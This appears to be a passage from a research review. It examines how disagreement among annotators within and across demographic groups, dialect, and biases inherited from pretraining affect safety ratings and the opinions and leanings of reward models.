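| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.196 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.540 |

The scores for men and women are close to 1 and not statistically significant. The scores for the three age groups are not significant either. Among the ethnic groups, only Latine annotators have a significant score (1.139). But combining gender with ethnicity reveals larger differences. White men agree with one another more than with outsiders, while white women and Asian women agree with outsiders more than with one another. A developer who recruited women as one group would combine Latine women,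 who are fairly cohesive, with Asian women, who are the least cohesive group in the data.

These results come from very few people. Prabhakaran and colleagues calculated 20 scores for single categories and for combinations of gender and ethnicity. Six passed the uncorrected 5% threshold, but only the score for white men remains significant after a correction for the number of tests. Their test counts only shuffled results that are more extreme in the same direction as the real one, so a meaningless label would pass about 10% of the time, or about twice in 20 tests. Chance probably does not explain all six results, but it could explain some of them, including the scores for Asian and white women.

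The ratios also make small gaps look large. If Asian women called a third of the conversations unsafe, their alphas would mean they agreed with one another 59% of the time and with outsiders 62%.

Agreement is low inside every group, and this matters more for recruitment. Latine women have the highest alpha, but at the same two-to-one split of labels, two of them would still disagree on about a third of the conversations. Alphas inside groups are somewhat higher in Ali and colleagues' experiment on changing the mix of annotators, described later, but at 0.33 to 0.44 they are still far from 1.

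### Region and age in offence ratings

The second dataset in the GRASP study, D3, is much larger, with 4,309 people in 21 countries rating how offensive social media comments were. Geography is informative in this dataset. People in sub-Saharan Africa score 1.361, North Americans 1.307 and Western Europeans 1.222, all significant after correction. The case for recruiting across regions to get a range of views on offensive language is therefore stronger than the case for balancing men and women when collecting DICES-style safety ratings.

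The Sinosphere, a region of East Asian countries with historical ties to Chinese culture, shows how a broad label can hide differences. Its overall score is 1.002, which means annotators there agree with one another about as much as with outsiders. But those over 50 score 2.225, so they agree with one another far more than with outsiders, while those aged 30 to 50 score 0.405, so they agree with one another far less. Both age-group results hold after the correction.

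The exact scores are uncertain. D3 has about three annotators from each region per comment, and only 104 of the 540 people in the Sinosphere are over 50. If the researchers assigned people to comments without regard to age, only about one comment in ten would have ratings from at least two over-50s in that region to compare. The alphas are also so close to zero that a small change in one can greatly change their ratio. The over-50s' score of 2.225 comes from dividing 0.137 by 0.061. If the second number had been 0.091, the score would have been 1.5.

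### Intersectional groups in a larger set of safety ratings

GRASP measures whether the members of a group agree with one another. Homan and colleagues instead estimated how likely people in each group are to call a conversation unsafe. They used 101,286 judgments by 252 people in the United States and India, including those in DICES-350. They fitted multilevel models that account for differences in how strict annotators are and how harmful conversations are. The models are Bayesian, so they give a probability for each possible effect.

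Ethnicity alone had no clear effect for most groups. The researchers estimated an 89% probability that men and women differ at all, but only a 38% probability that the difference is large. Combinations of ethnicity and gender had stronger effects. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than white men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than white annotators of either gender to choose something other than "safe". A single category for Asian women would average two groups that lean in opposite directions. Because this study includes the DICES-350 annotators, it does not independently confirm the GRASP results.

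Homan and colleagues also report a strong effect of age, although they contradict themselves about its direction. An age effect is compatible with the unremarkable GRASP scores for age in DICES-350, because a GRASP score of 1 does not rule out a difference between group averages. Alpha corrects for how often people use each label, so one age group can be stricter than another without its members agreeing more closely about which conversations are worst.

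Adding combinations of demographic categories hardly improved the predictions. The share of variation explained by demographic categories and the phase of data collection rose from 28.1% to 29.7%, but the total, including the effects of individual annotators and conversations, stayed at 60.4%. Homan and colleagues defend the more complex models as a better description of how categories interact, but say that they predict about as well as the simpler ones.

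Some of the most striking estimates are also the least certain. Indigenous annotators with no more than a high school education were an estimated 3.12 times as likely as white annotators to report unsafe content. But the dataset has only ten Indigenous annotators across all education levels, and the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, which is consistent with no difference or a very large one.

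### Predicting one person's judgment

The *ecological fallacy* is the error of treating a group's average as a description of each member. Without knowing anyone's ethnicity, the best guess is that all 48 Black and white annotators called the conversation about the lynching tree unsafe, which is right for 25 of them (52%). Guessing "unsafe" for every Black annotator and "not unsafe" for every white one is right for 32 (67%) but still wrong for 16. Across all 104 annotators, 61% of the women and 55% of the men called the conversation unsafe, so knowing gender doesn't change the best guess.

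Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether group labels improve predictions when a model already has examples of each person's judgments. They used 111,780 ratings of online comments as toxic or not, by 5,002 Americans, and trained three kinds of model:

- The baseline model processes each comment with a shared language model and then uses a separate output layer for each annotator.
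- The demographic model adds a layer that everyone in the same group shares, such as all annotators aged 25 to 34.
- The control model has the same extra layer, but the researchers shuffled people among the groups while keeping the relative group sizes.

The control is needed because an extra layer adds parameters, which might improve predictions even if the groups were meaningless. The researchers scored the models with macro F1, which gives equal weight to toxic and non-toxic labels, so a model cannot do well just by predicting the more common one.

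| Annotators | Baseline | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |

Models using real groups did not perform significantly better than those using shuffled groups or no groups. The same was true for education and sexual orientation. However, the models used one attribute at a time, and each already had about 22 ratings per person on average. The experiment therefore shows only that a single label added little to a person's own record, and labels may still help when there is no such record.

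A developer who recruits annotators by demographic category usually cares about people whose judgments the model has not seen, since the annotators are supposed to represent a much larger public. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, also tested predictions for such people. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 annotators had made 147,648 judgments of how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. They then trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to predict each judgment, using the kind of output layer that reward models have. The model received the text alone or with the annotator's demographics (age, gender, ethnicity and education), an annotator identifier, or both.

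When the researchers tested the model on new texts judged by annotators it had seen in training, demographics improved the predictions a little and identifiers improved them much more. Adding demographics to identifiers made no substantial difference. For new annotators, neither demographics nor identifiers improved more than negligibly on the text alone. Identifiers could not have helped, because the model had never seen those annotators' codes, but demographics could have if the model had learned how people in each group tend to judge.

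Demographics helped with familiar annotators mostly because the model used them as a substitute for identifiers. If only one annotator is an Asian woman aged 60 to 64 with a graduate degree, that description identifies her as surely as an ID number does. The researchers compared annotators who had unique combinations of attributes with annotators whose combinations were common. The gains were largest for the first group, and there were no consistent or substantial gains for the second.

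This is the best evidence here that demographic labels are poor predictors of individuals, but all of the annotators were in the United States and most of the experiments used one family of models. Even with identifiers, the predictions were only moderately accurate. The failure may also reflect how little there was to learn, because a real but small average difference between groups can be nearly useless for predicting one person's answer. Hu and Collier (2024), cited by Orlikowski and colleagues, found that annotators' characteristics alone explained less than 10% of the variance in a range of language datasets, three of which are also in this collection.

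Orlikowski and colleagues cite a conflicting result from Fleisig and colleagues (2023), who found that demographics improved predictions of individual ratings, while identifiers made them worse than using the text alone. The reason for the conflict is unclear. The number of judgments per person may matter, because a model cannot learn much from an identifier that appears only a few times, whereas a common demographic label appears often. Subject matter may also be important, since ethnicity is more likely to affect ratings of texts about race than ratings of ordinary emails.

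More detailed profiles might also work better. In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) used the toxicity data from the 2023 experiment and a second dataset on hate speech. Their profiles combined several attributes, including political ideology, and each was represented as a set of numbers. Training moved the profiles of two annotators closer together when they gave a text the same label and further apart when they disagreed. The resulting model had an F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.725 for hate speech and 0.645 for toxicity, compared with 0.608 and 0.543 for a model with a separate output layer for each annotator and no demographics.

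Zhang and Çöltekin conclude that rich combinations do help, and that the 2023 design failed because it had too few ratings to train a layer for each person. That criticism is reasonable, but they split their training and test data by text, not by annotator. From their counts, at least 2,262 of the 2,263 annotators in the hate speech test also appeared in training. Detailed profiles could therefore have identified individual annotators, as they did in *Beyond Demographics*. They do not report a test on new annotators or with shuffled profiles, either of which could distinguish this explanation from theirs.

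### Asking a language model to judge as a group member

Some developers replace human annotators with a language model and try to represent a group by describing one of its members in the prompt, which is called *demographic prompting*. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this on 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They used three of the five tasks in *Beyond Demographics* (intimacy, offensiveness and politeness) and compared each model's probabilities for the five possible ratings with the ratings people in the group gave.

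The researchers compared whole distributions of ratings because an average can hide disagreement. For one online comment, two of the four men chose the second-lowest offensiveness rating and two chose the middle one. Of the four women, two rated it not offensive at all, one chose the middle rating and one rated it very offensive. Both groups have the same average, but the women disagree much more among themselves.

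With no profile in the prompt, the models' ratings were generally closest to those of white and college-educated annotators. For the instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, adding a profile hardly changed how closely ratings matched annotators' ratings on average, because it improved the match in some cases and worsened it in others. On the five-step offensiveness scale, a Black profile moved these models' ratings about 0.3 of a step further from those of actual Black annotators. Profiles of women and Asian people also worsened the match, and profiles of Black women worsened it most. Larger models did not respond better to profiles than smaller ones.

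The profiles seem to have made the instruction-tuned models exaggerate differences between groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated offensiveness 0.052 above the overall average, but a Black profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women rated it only 0.003 above average, but a woman's profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Asian annotators gave emails below-average politeness ratings, while an Asian profile raised the models' politeness ratings.

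Each text has about six ratings across all groups, so the human distributions for any one group are rough. Occhipinti and colleagues checked their group comparisons with matched numbers of annotators and with a measure that uses only the most common rating. The average shifts are easier to trust than the fit on a particular text, and they are enough to show that prompting a model with a demographic profile is a poor replacement for ratings from people in the group. They do not show that the group label is uninformative, because the error lies in what the models associate with it.

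### Noise, unclear prompts and differences in taste

Within-group disagreement would matter much less if it came mostly from carelessness. Suppose everyone prefers a warm answer to a blunt one but, through inattention, picks it only 80% of the time. Two people would then agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and one person who judged the same pair twice would also give the same answer 68% of the time. If people agree with themselves no more often than they agree with one another, researchers have no evidence of stable differences between them.

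Some of the disagreement in the safety data may be of this kind. Annotators for DICES-350 rated each conversation on 16 aspects of safety, and Prabhakaran and colleagues counted a conversation as unsafe if an annotator marked any one of them "unsafe". An annotator who wrongly marked each aspect "unsafe" 2% of the time would label 28% of safe conversations as unsafe.

But noise cannot explain the results with annotator identifiers. In all five tasks of *Beyond Demographics*, knowing who had made earlier judgments helped to predict that person's judgments of new texts, which it would not have done if people differed only through random lapses. Identifiers also brought the predicted spread of ratings closer to the real one, particularly on texts that divided people. So annotators differ in stable ways, although these results don't show whether they differ in values or just in how they use a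 rating scale.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024; not the Meta team that created Community Alignment) investigated why people disagree when comparing chatbot answers. They used two datasets based mainly on real user requests. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, each with three to five annotators who scored the answers separately, so the researchers inferred preferences from the scores. After they left out cases with only ties or slight preferences, annotators favoured different answers for 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

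The researchers then read a sample of these pairs and recorded the likely reasons for the disagreement, often more than one per pair:

| Likely reason | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, for instance in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
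| How technical the answer is | 10% | 10% |

The objection about unclear tasks is partly right. About a fifth of the disagreements involved an unclear prompt, and a model could often resolve these by asking the user what they meant. Errors explain some of the others, since one annotator may notice a mistake that another misses. But the most common reason in both datasets was length. Clearer instructions would remove that disagreement only by telling annotators which length to prefer, which would replace their taste with the company's.

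The researchers inferred these reasons without asking the annotators. When three of the researchers independently coded the same pairs, they agreed moderately (0.59 and 0.58 on Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance). They did not break the disagreements down by demographic group, so the data do not show how much of the difference in taste lies inside groups.

Zhang and colleagues found that reward models were poor at distinguishing split opinions from agreement. One model, trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores from 1 to 5, rated two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on the better one, and still 1.34 points apart when they strongly preferred opposite answers. Training other models on every individual judgment did not solve the problem. It should in theory, but in practice a model has only a few judgments on each pair.

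Evidence from repeated judgments gives less support to the idea that disagreement is meaningful. In *Position*, the paper that proposed weighting annotators by reliability, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same or similar content more than once. In PRISM, 136 of 683 such pairs of scores (20%) differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which is hard to explain as a preference.

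Another test used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Annotators were usually fairly consistent when a prompt was reworded without changing its meaning. Their two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 17%.

The less consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average, than the more consistent half did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority judgment of whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Removing ratings that differed from a shared view only by random error would not have shifted the average so much.

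The filtered verdicts are not necessarily correct. Someone who rates nearly every prompt between 90 and 100 can rarely differ from themselves by 15 points, while someone who uses the middle of the scale easily can. This limit may partly explain the link between consistency and strictness. If so, a filter for consistency could remove lenient annotators along with unreliable ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

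Demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics also explained little or none of the inconsistency. A developer therefore cannot reduce it by recruiting from a different group, or assume that a group with much internal disagreement is simply careless.

A person's preferences might also change with working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress or exposure to distressing material could alter what annotators reward, such as by making them favour strong emotional validation. If many annotators work under the same strain, their choices could shift in the same direction, and averaging more of their choices would not remove the shift. The hypothesis is plausible and comes with a plan for testing it, but the effect has not yet been measured.

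### What changes when annotators compare answers

Apart from *Diverging Preferences*, most of this evidence concerns ratings of safety, toxicity or offence. Reward models usually learn from comparisons between responses, and using comparisons instead of ratings could change both how much annotators disagree and the pattern of their disagreement.

Suppose one annotator gives the warm answer a 5 and the blunt answer a 4, while another gives them a 3 and a 2. Their ratings differ, but both prefer the warm answer. A person's habit of scoring high or low doesn't change which answer they prefer, because it affects both scores equally. Annotator identifiers may have done so well in the rating tasks partly because they let the model learn such habits. The identifiers' advantage could therefore be smaller for comparisons, and so could disagreement within groups.

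Group differences might also be smaller on questions such as whether an answer should use a bulleted list, where ethnicity has a less obvious influence than it does on how people judge a joke about lynching. The closest evidence from choices between answers is Meta's five-country survey. It found that preferences vary mostly within countries, which supports the view that most disagreement lies inside groups, but that finding concerns only nationality.

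Researchers could measure disagreement within demographic groups directly, using the part of the Community Alignment data in which at least ten people judged each prompt. GRASP would work on these choices as it does on ratings. To separate lasting differences in preference from lapses of attention, researchers would also need some annotators to judge the same set of answers twice.

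## Whose opinions released reward models favour

Developers have publicly released many reward models, so researchers can compare the answers a model scores highly with the opinions of demographic groups, even when nobody has published who the annotators were.

### Reading an opinion from rewards

A reward model only scores answers, but a researcher can have it score every option in a survey question. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, turned those scores into percentages with the softmax function:

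$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}$$

Here $q$ is the question and $c$ is one of the options. Suppose a question asks whether a social change is good, neither good nor bad, or bad, and the model gives these options rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The formula yields 67%, 24% and 9%.

The next step is to compare these percentages with a group's answers. For ordered options, Elle used the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. With $N$ options, the alignment score for a question is

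$$1 - \frac{\text{distance}}{N-1}$$

and Elle averaged it over all questions. Suppose 50% of group A answer "good", 30% "neither" and 20% "bad". Matching the model to group A means moving 16.5 points from "good" to "neither" and 11 points from "neither" to "bad". The distance is 0.275, and the score is 1 − 0.275/2, or 0.86. If group B's answers are the reverse of group A's, its score is 0.56.

A high score does not always mean a shared opinion. A model that gave all three options the same reward would score 0.85 with both groups, almost as high as the first model's score with group A. It would score only 0.58 with a group in which 90% answered "good" and the rest split evenly. Models that give all options similar rewards therefore score higher with groups whose opinions are mixed than with groups whose members mostly agree.

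Surveys also measure people's own opinions, while annotators choose what a chatbot should write. Someone with firm views on abortion may still want a neutral answer from a chatbot, so a reward model can be close to a group's preferences about chatbots even when it is far from the group's survey answers.

### Which groups seven models matched

Elle tested seven open reward models, including three from the OpenAssistant project. The main source of human opinions was OpinionQA, a set of 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, with answers broken down into 60 groups. Elle also used PRISM, with a distance measure for unordered options.

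Scores varied more between models than between groups. Alignment with PRISM's respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 for the Beaver model to 0.930 for the larger of OpenAssistant's two Pythia models.

On OpinionQA, the best-matched groups included people with family incomes below $30,000 and people who chose "other" as their political party. Elle also describes the models as closest to Southerners with less formal education. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views matched worst. These results would be surprising if reward models simply reproduced the opinions of the mostly university-educated annotators that OpenAI and Anthropic have described, although these seven models learned from other data. Indifference could explain part of the pattern, since people with extreme political views probably agree with one another more on political questions. Running the same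 test on an indifferent model would show how much.

The seven models ranked the groups in fairly similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.67 between models. Agreement was highest for income groups (0.91) and much lower for ethnic groups (0.30). The correlation for gender was 0.43. With only two groups, this means that six of the seven models matched the same gender better. If each model were equally likely to favour either gender, a split at least that uneven would occur one time in eight. The correlations within demographic categories were also lower on PRISM, from 0.08 to 0.66. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so the results describe models that are now old.

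### Stereotypes and prompts for a target group

Elle also tested the models on stereotypes. In one question from the BBQ dataset, a Christian and a Muslim both flee the scene of a bombing, and the reward model scores three answers about who planted the bomb. Without more information, the correct answer is "unknown". In a second version, the Christian man confesses. Beaver never gave "unknown" the highest score, while OpenAssistant's smaller Pythia model tended to prefer it.

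Each item in a second dataset, StereoSet, contains a stereotyped sentence, one that contradicts the stereotype and one that makes no sense in context. UltraRM, which did well on BBQ, consistently preferred the stereotyped sentences. Beaver and two of the OpenAssistant models chose all three kinds about equally often, including the nonsense, which suggests that they could not do the task. The results show that some reward models favour stereotypes, but not that all seven share a particular prejudice.

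Elle also tried to move the rewards towards a target group by adding one of three things to the prompt: a short self-description, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question with a group member's answer. All three had statistically detectable but small effects (0.06 to 0.15 on a scale where 1 is the maximum), and most models matched the target group better without them. Occhipinti and colleagues found demographic profiles similarly unhelpful with language models.

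### Scientific abstracts as stand-ins for groups

In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) wanted to test reward models on each group's own questions. Many fairness tests instead change "he" to "she" in a prompt and check whether the answer changes, but people from different groups may ask different questions.

They defined a reward model as fair if its average reward is about the same for every group, provided the answers are equally good. For text, they took 2,000 abstracts from each of eight academic fields, including physics, economics and computer science, and treated each field as an occupational group. Each prompt gave a paper's title and asked for its abstract, and the real abstract was the answer. All eight reward models failed, and in each one at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields had significantly different average rewards.

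With 16,000 abstracts, even small differences are statistically significant. The published test statistics imply that an abstract's field explained about 3% to 18% of the variation in rewards, depending on the model.

The abstracts are poor stand-ins for demographic groups. Physicists differ in age, gender, ethnicity and country, and nobody asked them which answers they prefer. The abstracts may not be equally good answers to a prompt that contains only a title, even though experts wrote them all. Abstracts also differ between fields in length and amount of notation, and a reward model may respond to either.

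A more serious problem is that the test compares rewards across different prompts. Suppose a reward model adds 5 points to every answer to a physics prompt. This raises the average reward for physics but leaves the gaps between answers to the same prompt unchanged, so the predicted choices and the best language model under the usual training objective also stay the same. A reward model can therefore fail this test without treating physicists any worse.

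Song and colleagues also conclude that the best reward models are the fairest, because two top-ranked models had the smallest gaps as a percentage of their average reward. That percentage is not a sound way to compare models, because it depends on the arbitrary zero point of each model's rewards. One of those two models, Nemotron, had the second-largest differences between fields relative to the variation within them.

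### Dialect

Dialect is more closely linked to a demographic group, and researchers can vary it without changing the meaning. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 examples from RewardBench, a standard test in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer. They translated the text into African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak, using rules that speakers had checked.

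On average, the models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often after translation, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. When a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, one model ranked a refusal above an answer that gave out a PIN, but it reversed that ranking after translation. Because the test compares two answers to the same prompt, errors like this can affect what a language model learns.

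All 17 models also gave higher scores to answers in mainstream English than to versions translated into African American Language, but this may partly reflect awkward translation. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher and two showed no significant difference. This test is also limited, because most of the texts were social media posts and the researchers scored them without a prompt.

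Every model favoured a reply in mainstream English even when the prompt was in African American Language. It is unclear whether speakers of the dialect would object. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English.

*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026), a later study of ten reward models, kept the correct answer fixed and changed only the dialect of the question. The models gave the answer a higher reward when questions about algorithms were in standard English, but a slightly higher reward when questions about logic and planning were in African American Language. These differences were small and were between rewards for different prompts, so they may not affect training. They do not contradict the drop in accuracy that Mire and colleagues found.

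### Which annotators language models resemble

In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) looked for the annotators whose judgments of harmful content most resembled those of four small language models. These were ordinary language models, not reward models, but developers increasingly use such models in place of human annotators. The researchers built a profile of each model from cases where its label matched none of the human labels, then found the quarter of annotators closest to that profile.

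If demographics made no difference, about 25% of every group would be in that closest quarter. With profiles built on three other datasets, the share across ten groups ranged from about 22% for men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa to 29% for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. Lai and colleagues suggest that pretraining text underrepresents African perspectives, but they did not test this.

The pattern may be due to chance. The African group included 169 men, which gives a standard error of about 3 points, so 22% is only about one standard error below 25%. The similar results across models and datasets add little certainty, because every version used the same 169 men. When the researchers built the profiles on the same dataset as the annotators, the closest and furthest groups varied from model to model.

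### Where a leaning comes from

An audit can show that a reward model favours some opinions, but not why. Released models usually differ in their annotators, candidate answers, underlying language models and training methods all at once. If a model best matched the opinions of people under 30, the cause could be young annotators, pretraining text written mostly by young people, or candidate answers in a style young people like. To separate these explanations, researchers have to train models that differ in only one respect.

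Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied the influence of the underlying language model in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They first had ten released reward models score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about *agency*, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about *communion*, such as "love" and "friends". The difference was moderate, and even the Llama models' ten highest-scoring words included more about communion than agency.

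The researchers found the same difference in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma gave to these words, including in versions that had only been pretrained. They then trained new reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical comparisons and settings, so any difference between the new models had to come from the models they were built on. The gap was widest early in training and then narrowed. When the models were trained on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap stopped narrowing a third of the way through. Largely removing it took about 100,000.

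Training on more comparisons did not always remove inherited leanings. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed greatly from each other after more than 630,000, possibly because their training method deliberately preserves abilities of the underlying model. The controlled experiments used small models, one-word answers and only two kinds of value, so they do not show how many comparisons a developer would need to remove other inherited leanings.

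An inherited leaning can affect the final language model through the starting model's probabilities and, if the developer built the reward model on the same language model, also through the rewards.

Political leanings can also appear without any preference data. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) found that three released reward models gave higher average scores to left-leaning statements than to right-leaning ones on the same topics. The researchers then trained reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, after removing explicitly political content. Eleven of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset still leaned left. Annotators' political preferences cannot explain that leaning, but the researchers could not tell whether it came from pretraining or from something in the factual data.

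Another possible cause is the candidate answers, which cover a limited range in many datasets. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed language models through training and measured whether their answers supported, opposed or were neutral on topics such as immigration. Training the models to imitate example answers largely set these positions, and later training on two popular preference datasets changed them little. The preferred and rejected answers in those datasets usually took similar positions, so choosing between them conveyed little about values.

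To test this explanation, the researchers created pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the data favoured support for immigration, DPO raised the probability of a supportive answer by 53 percentage points in one Llama model. On the same data, PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, hardly changed it, probably because of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

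Annotators' choices still matter. In *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026), standard reward models trained on preference labels with a gender bias largely reproduced that bias. A reward built from separately scored criteria, such as accuracy and avoiding harm, passed on much less of it. Labels, candidate answers and the underlying model can thus all produce a leaning, but none of these experiments varied the underlying model and the demographic mix of annotators together, so we cannot tell from them how much of a released model's leaning comes from each.

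## What happens when the mix of annotators changes

Researchers can isolate the annotators' influence by keeping the model and training method fixed and changing whose judgments they train on. A few teams have tried this with real people's judgments.

### Group differences in 27,375 ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses ratings from 1,095 people recruited through Prolific. 563 lived in the United States, 525 lived in Germany, and seven did not give a country. Each person rated five answers on five scales (toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness), for a total of 27,375 ratings. The answers came from a pool of 1,761, and about three people rated each one.

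The researchers chose prompts about gender, many of them hostile. They generated the answers with a small language model without safety filtering, sometimes telling it to reply as an empathetic person or as a believer in patriarchy. The annotators therefore saw more varied and ruder answers than most preference datasets contain.

Ali and colleagues then estimated how each characteristic was related to the ratings, holding the others constant. Seven of the 70 estimates were statistically significant:

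| Comparison | Scale | Odds ratio | Second group's share if half of the first group agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Toxicity | 0.82 | 45% |
| Women and men | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 | 44% |
| Liberals and conservatives | Sensitivity | 1.28 | 56% |
| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 56% |
| White and Black annotators | Sensitivity | 1.58 | 61% |
| White and Black annotators | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 59% |
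| Aged 18 to 30 and aged 51 to 60 | Helpfulness | 0.59 | 37% |

Ali and colleagues describe the first row as men rating answers 18% less toxic than women did. The 18% is a difference in odds, so if half of the women agree that an answer is toxic, about 45% of the men do. Chance alone would produce three or four significant results among 70, and fewer than one at a stricter 1% threshold, but six of these seven pass that threshold. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any scale.

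### Models trained on one group's ratings

The researchers compared three pairs of groups. For each pair, they took equal numbers of ratings from the two groups and used DPO to train a separate model on each group's ratings. They repeated this with seven language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers, rating toxicity from 0 to 1 and emotional awareness as yes or no.

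Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White annotators' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black annotators' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. No group's model differed significantly on the scale it had not been trained for.

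In absolute terms these gaps are small. About five more answers in every hundred counted as emotionally aware, and toxicity fell by 3.5 points on a 100-point scale. Training on everybody's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, seven times the gap between the women's and men's models. For emotional awareness the comparison is less flattering to the training. Using everybody's ratings raised that score by only 0.083, so the gaps by politics and ethnicity are more than half as large as the whole benefit of training. (The full dataset was also larger, which makes this a rough comparison.)

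Some technical choices had bigger effects than the choice of annotator group. In joint training on toxicity and emotional awareness, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020.

The gaps have p-values between 0.001 and 0.010, but those come from pooling results across the seven models, which all learned from the same annotators. The p-values therefore suggest that an eighth model would show a similar gap, but they are weak evidence of what would happen with a new set of annotators.

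The ethnicity result is the most vulnerable to this problem. The study had 138 Black participants, who supplied at most 690 ratings on each scale. If 690 ratings were spread at random over the 1,761 answers, they would cover only about a third of them. An equally large set from white annotators would also cover about a third, but about two-thirds of the answers in either set would be missing from the other. Models trained on the two sets would then differ in which answers they learned from as well as in whose ratings they used.

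### Why a generous group can yield a lower-scoring model

Black and conservative annotators gave higher ratings for emotional awareness than white and liberal annotators did, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. These results are compatible because DPO learns only which of two answers was rated higher. If one group rates four answers 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a more generous group rates them 5, 4, 3 and 2, both produce the same six ordered pairs and should produce the same model.

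Generosity affects the training pairs when ratings reach the top of the scale. Suppose the stricter group rates four answers 5, 4, 3 and 2. The generous group would rate each answer two points higher, but the scale stops at 5, so its ratings are 5, 5, 5 and 4. The strict ratings yield six ordered pairs, while the generous ratings yield three, which all rank the worst answer last and don't separate the best answer from the two mediocre ones. A model trained on the generous ratings learns to avoid the worst answers but gets less training signal for improving on the mediocre ones. Men's lower toxicity ratings could have the same effect at the bottom of the scale. Ali and colleagues equalised the number of ratings from each group but do not report how many training pairs those ratings produced.

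The groups might also recognise emotional awareness in different answers. If so, the model trained on Black annotators' ratings could be better by their standards but get lower scores from GPT-4o-mini. This is plausible because Occhipinti and colleagues found that language models' unprompted ratings were generally closest to those of white and college-educated annotators. Two experts checked GPT-4o-mini's scores on 50 answers and agreed with them 85% of the time, but that check cannot show whether the scores match one group's standards better than another's. To find out, people from each group would have to rate the trained models' answers.

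Ali and colleagues argue that including more perspectives makes models safer, based mainly on a different experiment from the one that produced these scores. A developer who took the scores at face value would do nearly the opposite and hire white liberals to judge emotional awareness and women to judge toxicity.

### Keeping or removing disagreement

At least two people rated every answer, and on about 85% of answers they did not all give the same rating. The researchers handled these disagreements in five ways, trained the seven models on each version of the toxicity ratings and compared them with the untrained models. The middle column follows from the size of the dataset and the rate of disagreement:

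| Treatment of the ratings | Labels left | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| Take one rating at random | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | about 260 | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping every rating worked 53% better than majority voting and about six times as well as requiring consensus. The amount of data could explain much of this. The consensus version had about a twentieth as many labels as the full version, and Ali and colleagues report no run in which they made the versions the same size. The difference between using one random rating per answer (0.146) and using all of them (0.242) is also what one would expect from tripling the data.

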